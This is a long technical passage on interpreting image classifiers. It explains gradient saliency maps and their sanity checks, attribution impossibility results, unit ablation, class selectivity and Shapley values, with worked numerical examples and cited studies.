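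A dictionary also depends on the choices of the people who train it. Colin and colleagues used CRAFT instead of a sparse autoencoder partly because the autoencoder's results are sensitive to the training settings, but CRAFT also requires someone to choose the number of directions. In the teapot example, a dictionary with two directions can represent only cats and cars, and it needs a third to include teapots.

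In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in language models. Larger dictionaries contained directions that captured information missing from smaller ones, but many of these larger dictionaries' directions could themselves be broken down. A direction for Einstein, for instance, split into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Neither size gave a final list of features, and the method provides no rule for choosing the level of detail.

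## What gradient maps show about a unit and about a class

Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image for a unit or a learned direction, whereas a saliency map describes an ordinary photograph. The map consists of the derivatives that link pixels, units and classes through the chain rule. What it can explain depends first on whether it is computed for a unit or for a class.

### The map of a unit and the map of a class

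The map of unit u gives ∂a_u/∂x_i for every pixel i, and the map of class c gives ∂y_c/∂x_i. In the three-pixel network, the maps for two images are:

| Image | Map of h₁ | Map of A | Map of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |

The map of h₁ is the same for both images, although h₁ supports A in the first and counts against B in the second. The map can't show this difference because, like the unit's feature visualisation, it doesn't involve the layers above the unit.

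The map of a class involves every layer, but it does not show what each unit contributes. Each of its values is a sum over all the units of a layer, and many different sets of terms have the same sum. Suppose the score is h₁ − 2g, where g = (x₁ + x₂)/2 is the unit with the same most activating image as h₁. For the image (1, 1, 0), slightly darkening the first pixel lowers h₁ and 2g by the same amount, so the map is zero at that pixel even though both units respond to it and affect the score.

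### What each method computes

Plain gradient maps of trained networks tend to look noisy, and several other methods produce cleaner pictures by changing how the derivative passes backwards through the network. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write three of them in the same form. A signal starts at the class score with a value of 1 and travels down towards the pixels. Let R be the signal that reaches a ReLU from above, T the signal that continues below it, and a the unit's activation on the photograph. With pos(z) equal to 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise, the rules are

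plain gradient: T = R · pos(a)

deconvolution: T = R · pos(R)

guided backpropagation: T = R · pos(a) · pos(R)

The plain gradient lets the signal through wherever the unit was active. Deconvolution, the method of Zeiler and Fergus, instead lets it through wherever the signal is positive, even if the unit was inactive. Guided backpropagation requires both. On the image (1, 1, 1) the three rules give different maps:

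| Method | Map of A | Map of B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (−1, −1, 2) |
| Deconvolution | (1, 1, −2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |

Only the first row contains derivatives. Neither modified method shows that the bright pair counts against B. Deconvolution also marks all three pixels for A, although no small change to this image affects A.

Integrated gradients compares the image x with a baseline x̄, usually a black image. It moves from the baseline to the image in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

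IG_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y_c/∂x_i (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

For class A and the image (1, 1, 0), the line from the black baseline to the image consists of the points (α, α, 0). The slope for each of the first two pixels is 0 until α reaches ½ and 1 after that, so each pixel's attribution is ½. The attributions add up to 1, which is A's value on the image minus its value on the baseline. Gradient × input, the simple attribution method that failed to mark the dark third pixel, is related to this method.

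Grad-CAM doesn't go back to the pixels at all. It stops at the last convolutional layer, averages the derivative of the class score over the Z positions of each channel, and uses these averages to weight the channels:

α_u = (1/Z) Σ_p ∂y_c/∂a_u(p)

map(p) = ReLU( Σ_u α_u · a_u(p) )

In ResNet-50 and InceptionV1, a class score is a weighted sum of averaged channels, so α_u is w_cu/Z. Before the ReLU, the map's value at each position therefore equals what that position adds to the class score. But ResNet-50's map has only 49 positions, each combining 2,048 channels. A single position can depend on most of the photograph, so a high value over a dog's ear doesn't prove that the ear caused it.

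SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, and guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel.

### When every slope is zero

A derivative describes only very small changes. On the image (0.4, 0.4, 0), the first two pixels add up to 0.8, so h₁ is 0 and stays 0 if either changes slightly. The third pixel can only get brighter, which also leaves A at 0. The gradient of A is therefore zero at every pixel, yet raising the first two pixels to 1 takes A from 0 to 1.

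A class map is unlikely to be entirely blank in a trained network, because some of the network's many units are active for any image. Hidden units often have blank maps, because a unit's map is blank whenever the ReLU holds the unit at zero. The map is equally blank whether the unit is just below its threshold or nothing resembling this photograph would activate it.

Integrated gradients doesn't solve the problem by itself. With a black baseline it also gives (0, 0, 0) for this image, because A stays at 0 along the whole line from the baseline to the image. With (1, 1, 0) as the baseline it gives −½ for each of the first two pixels, because they are darker than in the baseline. Both results are correct, but each explains the change in A from a different baseline.

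The choice of baseline can also change the map by accident. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that produce identical outputs for handwritten digits, one with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other with values from −1 to 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros produced different maps for the two networks, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Using a black baseline in both networks removed the difference. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation have no baseline, and each method produced the same map for both networks.

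### Maps of a network with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. They devised two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

The first test replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers. It did this in 17 steps, starting at the class scores and working down to the pixels, and compared the map after each step with the original. The test also covered smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random.

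Integrated gradients and gradient × input maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline after several blocks had random weights. But the signs of the values changed, and with signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so a background of zeros stays blank and the object stands out even if the gradient is pure noise.

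In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorise them, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images. These networks perform no better than chance on new images. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps again differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive values to most of a handwritten zero, and the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input looked plausible enough to mislead an analyst.

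Even a plain gradient can behave like an edge detector in a simple enough network. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that applies a single 3 × 3 filter everywhere, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter's weights at the neighbouring positions where the filter is active. In a uniform area the filter is active either everywhere or nowhere, so all the pixels get the same value. Near an edge the pattern of activity changes, so the edge appears in the map whatever the weights are. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that people find edges important, so a map full of edges will seem right to them even if it has nothing to do with the network's decision.

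### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie and colleagues derived this behaviour mathematically for a network with one convolutional layer and random weights throughout. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights between the filters and the class score, then adds up the filters that were active on each patch of the image. A filter w is active on a patch v only if w · v is positive, so every filter in the sum points at least slightly towards the patch. In all other directions the filters are random and cancel out. With enough filters, their average is therefore proportional to the patch:

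average of w, over filters with w · v > 0 ∝ v/‖v‖

Adding up the results for all patches approximately redraws the photograph, and it doesn't matter which class the signal started from.

If either of the two conditions is missing, the map is noise. The plain gradient keeps the negative weights to the class score, and these cancel the positive ones. Deconvolution includes filters that point away from the patch, so the filters cancel one another. A max-pooling layer passes the signal back mainly to places where a filter was active, so with such a layer deconvolution also redraws the image, although with odd textures.

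The redrawing also requires small filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that a fairly accurate result takes at most about a thousand filters of 27 weights each. A fully connected network, where every unit is connected to the whole image, would need an impractically large number of units. The researchers found that 70,000 hidden units redrew a small image less well than 64 convolutional filters did.

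Training changes the picture somewhat. First-layer filters learn to respond to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and later layers remove more of the image. In VGG-16, what remains is a clean drawing of the main object. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights only up to the last group of convolutional layers and left the layers above it random. The drawing was almost the same as in the fully trained network. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed.

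They also argue that guided maps of different units in the first fully connected layer are nearly identical, which would make these maps useless even for telling one unit from another. Their evidence is that the weights of two such units have similar histograms, but this isn't enough, because two units can have the same weights in different places and respond to quite different things. They have better evidence that guided maps are insensitive to class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, guided maps for two random classes were much closer together than plain gradient maps were. Some of that gap may come from noise in the plain gradients, though, since two noisy maps are far apart whatever they mean.

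### How much the randomisation test can decide

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the images in the original test make it too easy for a method to fail. If an image contains one digit on an empty background, the correct map for a trained network marks the digit. A random network may also react mainly to the digit, and then its map matches the trained network's even if the method works perfectly.

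They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the image. In one, they placed two small ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the espresso the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on such pairs to about 77% accuracy. In their example, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso in the trained network, but both pictures in a random one. Another task used digits accompanied by simple shapes, and the maps showed whichever of the two the network was trained to name.

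This result is compatible with that of Nie and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. By Nie and colleagues' account, a guided map shows which patches get through the convolutional layers, and a network trained to ignore baboons may well have learned to block baboon patches early. The map would then depend on training but not on the class for which it is computed. Yona and Greenfeld present examples rather than measurements, so it is unclear how reliably this works.

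Noise causes a different problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) analyse in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of about zero, which makes the factor close to zero. A method that outputs random noise, without looking at the network, would thus get one of the best possible scores. Since gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, part of their success in the test may have the same cause.

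Randomising the upper layers also changes the network less than expected. In a ResNet, the shortcuts carry activations past the random weights. After Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar. In any ReLU network, strong activations in the untouched lower layers also tend to dominate the result. Suppose half of a unit's inputs are ten times as large as the other half and the weights are random. When the sum from the large inputs is positive, the sum from the small ones exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activated the network before randomisation are therefore likely to stand out afterwards.

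Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the network does. They want researchers to use the test only to establish whether a method reacts to randomisation, not to rank the methods that do. That seems the right use for it. However, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including integrated gradients without the multiplication by the input, reacts to random weights, but that this depends on how one draws the weights.

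Some researchers have changed their methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient × input that is much more sensitive to random weights in VGG-19. The test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of a vision transformer, using rank correlations and ordinary correlations instead of SSIM.

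### Adding the same function to every class score

A map may depend on the trained weights and still not explain why the network prefers one class to another. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove this in a few lines. Let g(x) be any function of the image, and add it to every class score. The softmax probability of class c becomes

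e^(y_c + g) / Σ_k e^(y_k + g) = e^(y_c) / Σ_k e^(y_k)

because e^g cancels. The new network gives every photograph the same probabilities as before, but the gradient of every class score has changed by the gradient of g. Since g is arbitrary, so is the map.

Suppose we add 5x₃ to both A and B in the three-pixel network. On (1, 1, 0), the map of A changes from (1, 1, −2) to (1, 1, 3). The third pixel used to count against A and now appears to be the strongest evidence for it, although the probabilities haven't changed for any image. The map of B changes from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 5), so the difference between the two maps is still (1, 1, −2).

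*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) carries out such a change on a real classifier.

The paper alters a pretrained VGG19 without changing its output probabilities. Heatmaps of the class scores at the last convolutional layer then highlight the upper left corner of every photograph, whatever it shows, while heatmaps of the probabilities do not change.

The gradient of a log probability is immune to this change. It equals

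∂ log p_c/∂x_i = ∂y_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k · ∂y_k/∂x_i

and g drops out of the difference. In the example, it is about (0.27, 0.27, −0.54) both before and after. But it has weaknesses of its own. When the network is nearly certain, the gradient is close to zero and small disturbances can dominate it. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a very fine, very weak ripple to the loss (the negative log probability) barely changes its value but can change its gradient enormously.

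The argument doesn't affect the map of a hidden unit. One can compute g in additional units and add it to the class scores at the end, so the original units keep their activations and their maps. The argument does affect the map of a class score, because the score of one class means little without the scores of the others.

An ordinary classifier has no arbitrary g added to it, and its gradient maps often mark the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the maps do this because a class score also acts as a rough measure of how typical an image is of the class. The gradient would then show how to make the photograph more typical of the class, rather than why the network chose that class. The same would apply to pictures that maximise a class score.

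To test this, Srinivas and Fleuret trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They added terms to the training that made the scores either better or worse measures of typicality. They then used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels, replaced these with the image's average colour, and checked how accurate the ordinary network remained. Gradients from the networks with better measures of typicality identified unimportant pixels more accurately than the ordinary network's own gradients did. Since another network's map can predict a network's behaviour better than its own map does, the maps must partly reflect the images rather than the particular network. They advise against using gradients of class scores to interpret classifiers.

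### Attributions that add up correctly

Integrated gradients has two properties that seem to make it more trustworthy than a plain gradient. It is complete, meaning the values it assigns to the pixels add up to the difference between the scores on the image and the baseline. It is also linear, which here means that if a score is a sum of functions, one for each pixel, the value assigned to each pixel depends only on that pixel's function. SHAP, another widely used method, has both properties and usually takes the training data as its baseline.

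Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that these properties don't help a user predict what happens when a pixel changes. An image with a single pixel is enough to see why. Consider two scores:

f₁ = x

f₂ = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − ¼)

f₁ and f₂ are both 0 on a black baseline and ½ at x = ½, so any complete method assigns the pixel ½ in both cases. But brightening the pixel slightly from x = ½ raises f₁ and lowers f₂.

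In the general theorem, a user must decide between two possible behaviours near the image, such as a rising and a falling score, from the attribution alone. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the network on which the user does worst. For every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

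specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which a user can also achieve by tossing a coin.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values outside the small range of changes that the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the possible networks must be varied enough to combine any chosen behaviour inside that range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition, but purely linear models don't, and most attribution methods are correct for them. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the changes are sufficiently small, because the gradient measures the effect of such changes.

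The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, like that of Geirhos and colleagues on most activating images, guarantees only that misleading cases exist. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on trained networks. For each dataset, they trained ten networks, chose 20 test examples and varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. They tested whether the attribution predicted the direction of the effect, and whether it identified the features with a large effect. On tabular data, plain gradients and other local methods could do better than SHAP and integrated gradients. On images, all the methods did about as well as guessing.

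The image result is discouraging, but the task was harder than what people usually use maps for, which is to find regions. The features were individual pixels, and changing one pixel has very little effect on most photographs. A map could be wrong about most pixels and still highlight the right part of the image.

### Using a map to find where to look

The evidence for gradient maps is most favourable when they are used to locate a region. In Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, where the correct answer was known in advance, the maps marked the object that determined the label. Binder and colleagues tested location on ordinary photographs, with ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks. They blurred the 30 regions with the highest values in each map, one after another, and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than plain gradients, gradient × input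 and integrated gradients, although it had failed the randomisation test.

This doesn't mean guided backpropagation explains the decision. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a method that redraws the object will usually mark the regions that matter, even if it would draw much the same thing for any class. Blurring also produces images unlike those in the training data, and covering regions differently could change the ranking, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge.

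Rankings of attribution methods also depend on whether the methods are used to explain scores or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods related to Grad-CAM tend to do better with probabilities and methods related to integrated gradients with scores. The performance of plain gradient methods varies considerably between the two. A claim that one method is the best means little without such details.

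The maps don't seem to help people much in predicting a network's output. Leavitt and Morcos cite two experiments. In one, where a network answered questions about pictures, saliency maps didn't improve people's predictions, and in the other they improved them only slightly.

A gradient map of a hidden unit can still save work by suggesting what to test. If a unit responds strongly to a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball and its gradient is large mainly around the ball, we can cover the ball and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test in general, since running the network on changed inputs measures effects that an attribution can only suggest. If covering the ball lowers the activation, the unit depends on something in that region, but it could be the ball's colour, fuzzy texture or round outline.

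## What happens to the classes when a unit is removed

Covering the ball in a photograph tests what a unit responds to. To find out how the unit contributes to classification, researchers remove it and leave the photographs unchanged. In this procedure, called ablation, they usually set the unit's activation to zero for every image and classify the test images again without retraining the network. If the network now does worse at something, it was relying on the unit for it.

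The result of an ablation, unlike a feature visualisation, depends on the layers above the unit, but researchers still have to choose which effect to measure. In 2018, one group measured performance over all classes together, another measured it class by class, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether selective units are worth studying.

### Selectivity and overall performance

A unit is class-selective if it responds much more strongly to one class than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this with an index adapted from neuroscience:

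selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 on all other classes has an index of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5.

The index also gives high scores to units that respond to many related classes. A unit that responds equally to 100 dog breeds out of 1,000 classes, and to nothing else, scores about 0.82. The size of the activations doesn't affect the score, so averages of 0.003 and 0.001 also give 0.5. The weights above the unit don't affect it either, so a unit that the later layers don't use can score 1. The index measures only how a unit responds to the input, so it doesn't show whether selective units matter to the output.

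Morcos and colleagues tested whether class-selective units matter more in three networks: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They removed one unit at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. In the digit network, selectivity had almost no rank correlation with the rise in loss (0.095), and many highly selective units made little difference when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was negative (−0.428), so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and in the later layers selectivity was unrelated to the rise in loss. Selective units did not appear to matter more in the ImageNet network either.

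Other results in the paper suggest that good classifiers don't depend heavily on any one unit. As Morcos and colleagues removed more units, networks that had to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images lost accuracy more slowly than the five that did worst.

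Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that studying such units, or searching for the input that activates a unit most strongly, "may be misleading". They cautioned that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels, and didn't know whether the result would also hold for features.

### Damage to a few classes

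In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with AlexNet and ResNet-18, but recorded the accuracy for each class separately. They trained the networks on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in this layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

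These losses almost disappear in an average. If a unit's removal takes 50 points from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and leaves the other 999 unchanged, the overall accuracy falls by

50 / 1,000 = 0.05 points

or 25 of the 50,000 validation images. If each of the other classes also gains about 0.05 points, the overall accuracy doesn't change at all. In the case of the bed unit, there were 200 test photographs per class, or 73,000 in all. The overall drop of 0.2 points is a net loss of about 146 photographs. Youth hostels account for 46 of them and bedrooms for 30, so just two classes make up about half of the loss.

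Averaging explains why the overall losses are small, but it doesn't fully explain the missing correlation, because a rank correlation depends only on the order of the losses. Removing an unselective unit can also do as much total damage as removing a selective one, by hurting many classes slightly. If removing one unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on a single class, and removing another lowers it by 0.1 points on each of 500 classes, both removals lower overall accuracy by 0.05 points.

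Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in the AlexNet trained on Places. Removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but more damage to the worst-affected class. The explanation works less well for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. A loss of 50 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points, which is large enough to notice, yet Morcos and colleagues found the negative correlation on this dataset. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it.

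Looking at the worst-affected class also poses a statistical problem, because some class will always do badly by chance. Suppose removing a unit turned 4% of the answers from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right, at random. With 200 photographs per class, the worst-affected of the 365 classes would still lose about 6 points. In ImageNet, with 50 photographs for each of 1,000 classes, it would lose about 13. Small maximum losses therefore mean little, but chance is a poor explanation for the 23 points lost by youth hostels. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions instead of units and found smaller maximum losses, even though those losses are open to the same kind of chance effect.

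The classes harmed by removing a unit often match what the unit responds to. When Zhou and colleagues removed a wheel unit from the ImageNet network, the classes harmed most were ones in which wheels are an important part. So a picture of a wheel can lead to the correct guess that the unit supports wheeled vehicles. Other cases are harder to guess, such as a unit for trade signs on a white background that mattered most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles.

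Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which of the 365 scene classes would lose most from a unit's removal, based on how well the unit matched a long list of labelled visual concepts. The classifier was right 38.67% of the time on units from two networks that were not in its training data. Predictions based on class selectivity were right about as often (38.08%). Both methods did far better than picking a class at random, but they still gave the wrong class in most cases.

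### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) provide the strongest evidence that nameable units matter to particular classes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, they studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene.

The researchers named the units using a separate program that marks where each of 1,825 concepts appears in a photograph. For each unit, they marked where its activation was in its top 1% and chose the concept whose regions overlapped most with those places, measured by intersection over union. Unit 150, for example, matched airplanes, although the training labels were scenes such as runways and hangars and included no airplane class. A threshold on this unit's activation separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared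 with 50% for guessing. But the unit's overlap with the airplane regions was only 9%. A name chosen this way is the best match on a list and may not fully describe the unit.

Bau and colleagues then removed each unit separately and ranked the units by how much each removal reduced the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups of them on other images, so the results don't simply reflect units that happened to look important on the training images.

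| Units removed | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The accuracies in the middle column give ski resorts and all other scenes equal weight. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means that it recognises only about 7% after 20 of its 512 units are removed. Across all the classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class reduces accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, whereas keeping those 20 and removing the other 492 lowers accuracy by an average of only 3.6 points.

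Removing the 20 units also lowers accuracy on classes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy falls by 0.7 points, which adds up to about 256 points across all the classes. On the assumption above, ski resorts account for about 56 of these, so the other classes together lose about 200. This makes sense if the units detect snow and trees, which appear in many scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that the units with the clearest names tended to be important to many classes, while those important to one class or none were harder to name.

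The result for the 20 remaining units is weaker evidence than the results of removing the most important units. Most scenes contain no snow, so a network that could detect only snow would already separate ski resorts from nearly everything else. The reduced network's overall accuracy is 2.1%, so it has lost most of what it would need to tell similar scenes apart. Removing the most important units shows that the network relies on a small set of units to recognise ski resorts. At least the top four respond to things one would expect to find there.

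### Training a network to be less selective

Ablation tests a network that has already learned to use its units. It can't show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by changing the training. They added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

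The average is taken over the units in each convolutional layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training reduces it, and a positive α rewards it. The final output layer is excluded because its units have to be selective for classes.

In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α = −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting, and accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only 2 percentage points of accuracy.

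A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. The penalty generally lowered this maximum too, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers, just below the class scores, the maximum stayed about the same however strong the penalty was. Combinations that separate the classes were evidently still available there even when single units were less selective.

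These experiments show that a classifier can do well with much less class selectivity than ordinary training produces, but they don't show that the selective units of an ordinary network are unimportant. The AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied has a bed unit and recognises bedrooms less well when that unit is removed, although a network without one may learn to recognise bedrooms in another way. Class selectivity also differs from selectivity for a nameable feature. A snow detector that helps with twenty kinds of scene is less class-selective than one that helps with a single kind, so the penalty would favour the first.

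### When another unit can take over

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing one unit can give a misleading result when several units do the same job. Suppose a score y depends on two units:

y = min(1, u₁ + u₂)

If both units have an activation of 1, y is 1. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other is enough, but removing both takes y to 0. Someone who removed only one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. The opposite happens if y = ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), which needs both units:

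| | min(1, u₁ + u₂) | ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both units present | 1 | 1 |
| u₁ removed | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ removed | 1 | 0 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

Here each removal destroys the whole score, so each unit seems to be responsible for all of it.

Redundancy may account for part of the dispute about selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but that their results suggested selectivity is beneficial when they removed more and more units together.

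Removing groups of units solves the problem in principle, but there are too many groups to try. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and about 4 × 10³⁵ groups of 20, so researchers need a rule for choosing which groups to remove. Bau and colleagues chose the units whose individual removal did the most damage. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, which at each step removes whichever unit lowers the class's accuracy most, given the units already removed. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on a scene class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. Both rules can miss a redundant pair, because removing either unit alone does no damage.

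Shapley values, which come from game theory, take the combinations into account by dividing the credit among the units. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the units in the set S are present. The Shapley value of unit i, out of n units, is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where S runs over all sets of the other units, |S| is the number of units in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. This is the same as adding the units one by one in every possible order and averaging how much V rises when unit i arrives. For min(1, u₁ + u₂), whichever unit arrives first raises y from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets ½. The values always add up to the difference between the complete network's performance and its performance with every unit removed.

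Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied the method to the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3. With that many filters, the number of sets in the formula has more than 5,000 digits, so they estimated the values from random orders instead. They also used two shortcuts, each of which made the calculation roughly ten times faster. They stopped measuring contributions once too few filters were left for the network to work, and they concentrated on filters that might belong in the top 100.

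Removing the 10 filters with the highest values lowered the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also calculated values for individual classes, leaving out filters that were important to the network as a whole. One of the top filters for zebras responds to diagonal stripes. For dumbbells, one responds to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells. For each of the four classes they present, removing 40 filters chosen this way made the network much worse at recognising that class but left its overall accuracy intact.

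These numbers depend on how one removes a filter. Ghorbani and Zou fixed its output at its average to preserve the typical signal that the next layer receives. Morcos and colleagues had compared this method with setting units to zero on CIFAR-10, and found that fixing units at their averages did more damage. This is probably because a ReLU unit often outputs zero but may rarely output its average. The drop from 74% to 38% may therefore partly reflect the replacement value, although the same replacement was harmless for random filters.

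Shapley values also don't show whether two units can replace each other or are both required. For ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), the unit added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1, so averaging over both orders again gives each unit ½. Ablation distinguishes the two cases if we remove the units one at a time and then together.

How much redundancy a network has depends on how it was trained. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values in small fully connected networks with 200 hidden units that classified handwritten digits. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, removing the 40 units with the highest values reduced accuracy to chance, and removing the other 160 made no difference. Without the penalty, removing the top 40 units still left accuracy at 50%. Some units in the unpenalised networks helped with certain digits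 and hurt others, which a single value for overall accuracy would hide.

### Removing all the face units

One can also remove a group of units chosen in advance because they respond to the same thing, which reduces the problem of redundancy if such units can replace each other. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did this in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels. To find the units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words, they showed the network images that neuroscientists use to locate specialised regions of the human brain. They then trained a layer on top of the network to score the classes, and set all the units of one kind to zero throughout the network.

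Removing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) by an average of 53 points on the ten most affected ImageNet classes. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same ten classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used one set of images to choose the ten classes and another to measure the drop, which rules out picking classes that had suffered by chance. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the affected classes included dog breeds, seat belts and cradles. Removing the word units lowered accuracy on padlocks and wallets, but also on insects, which few people would have predicted from the label "word unit".

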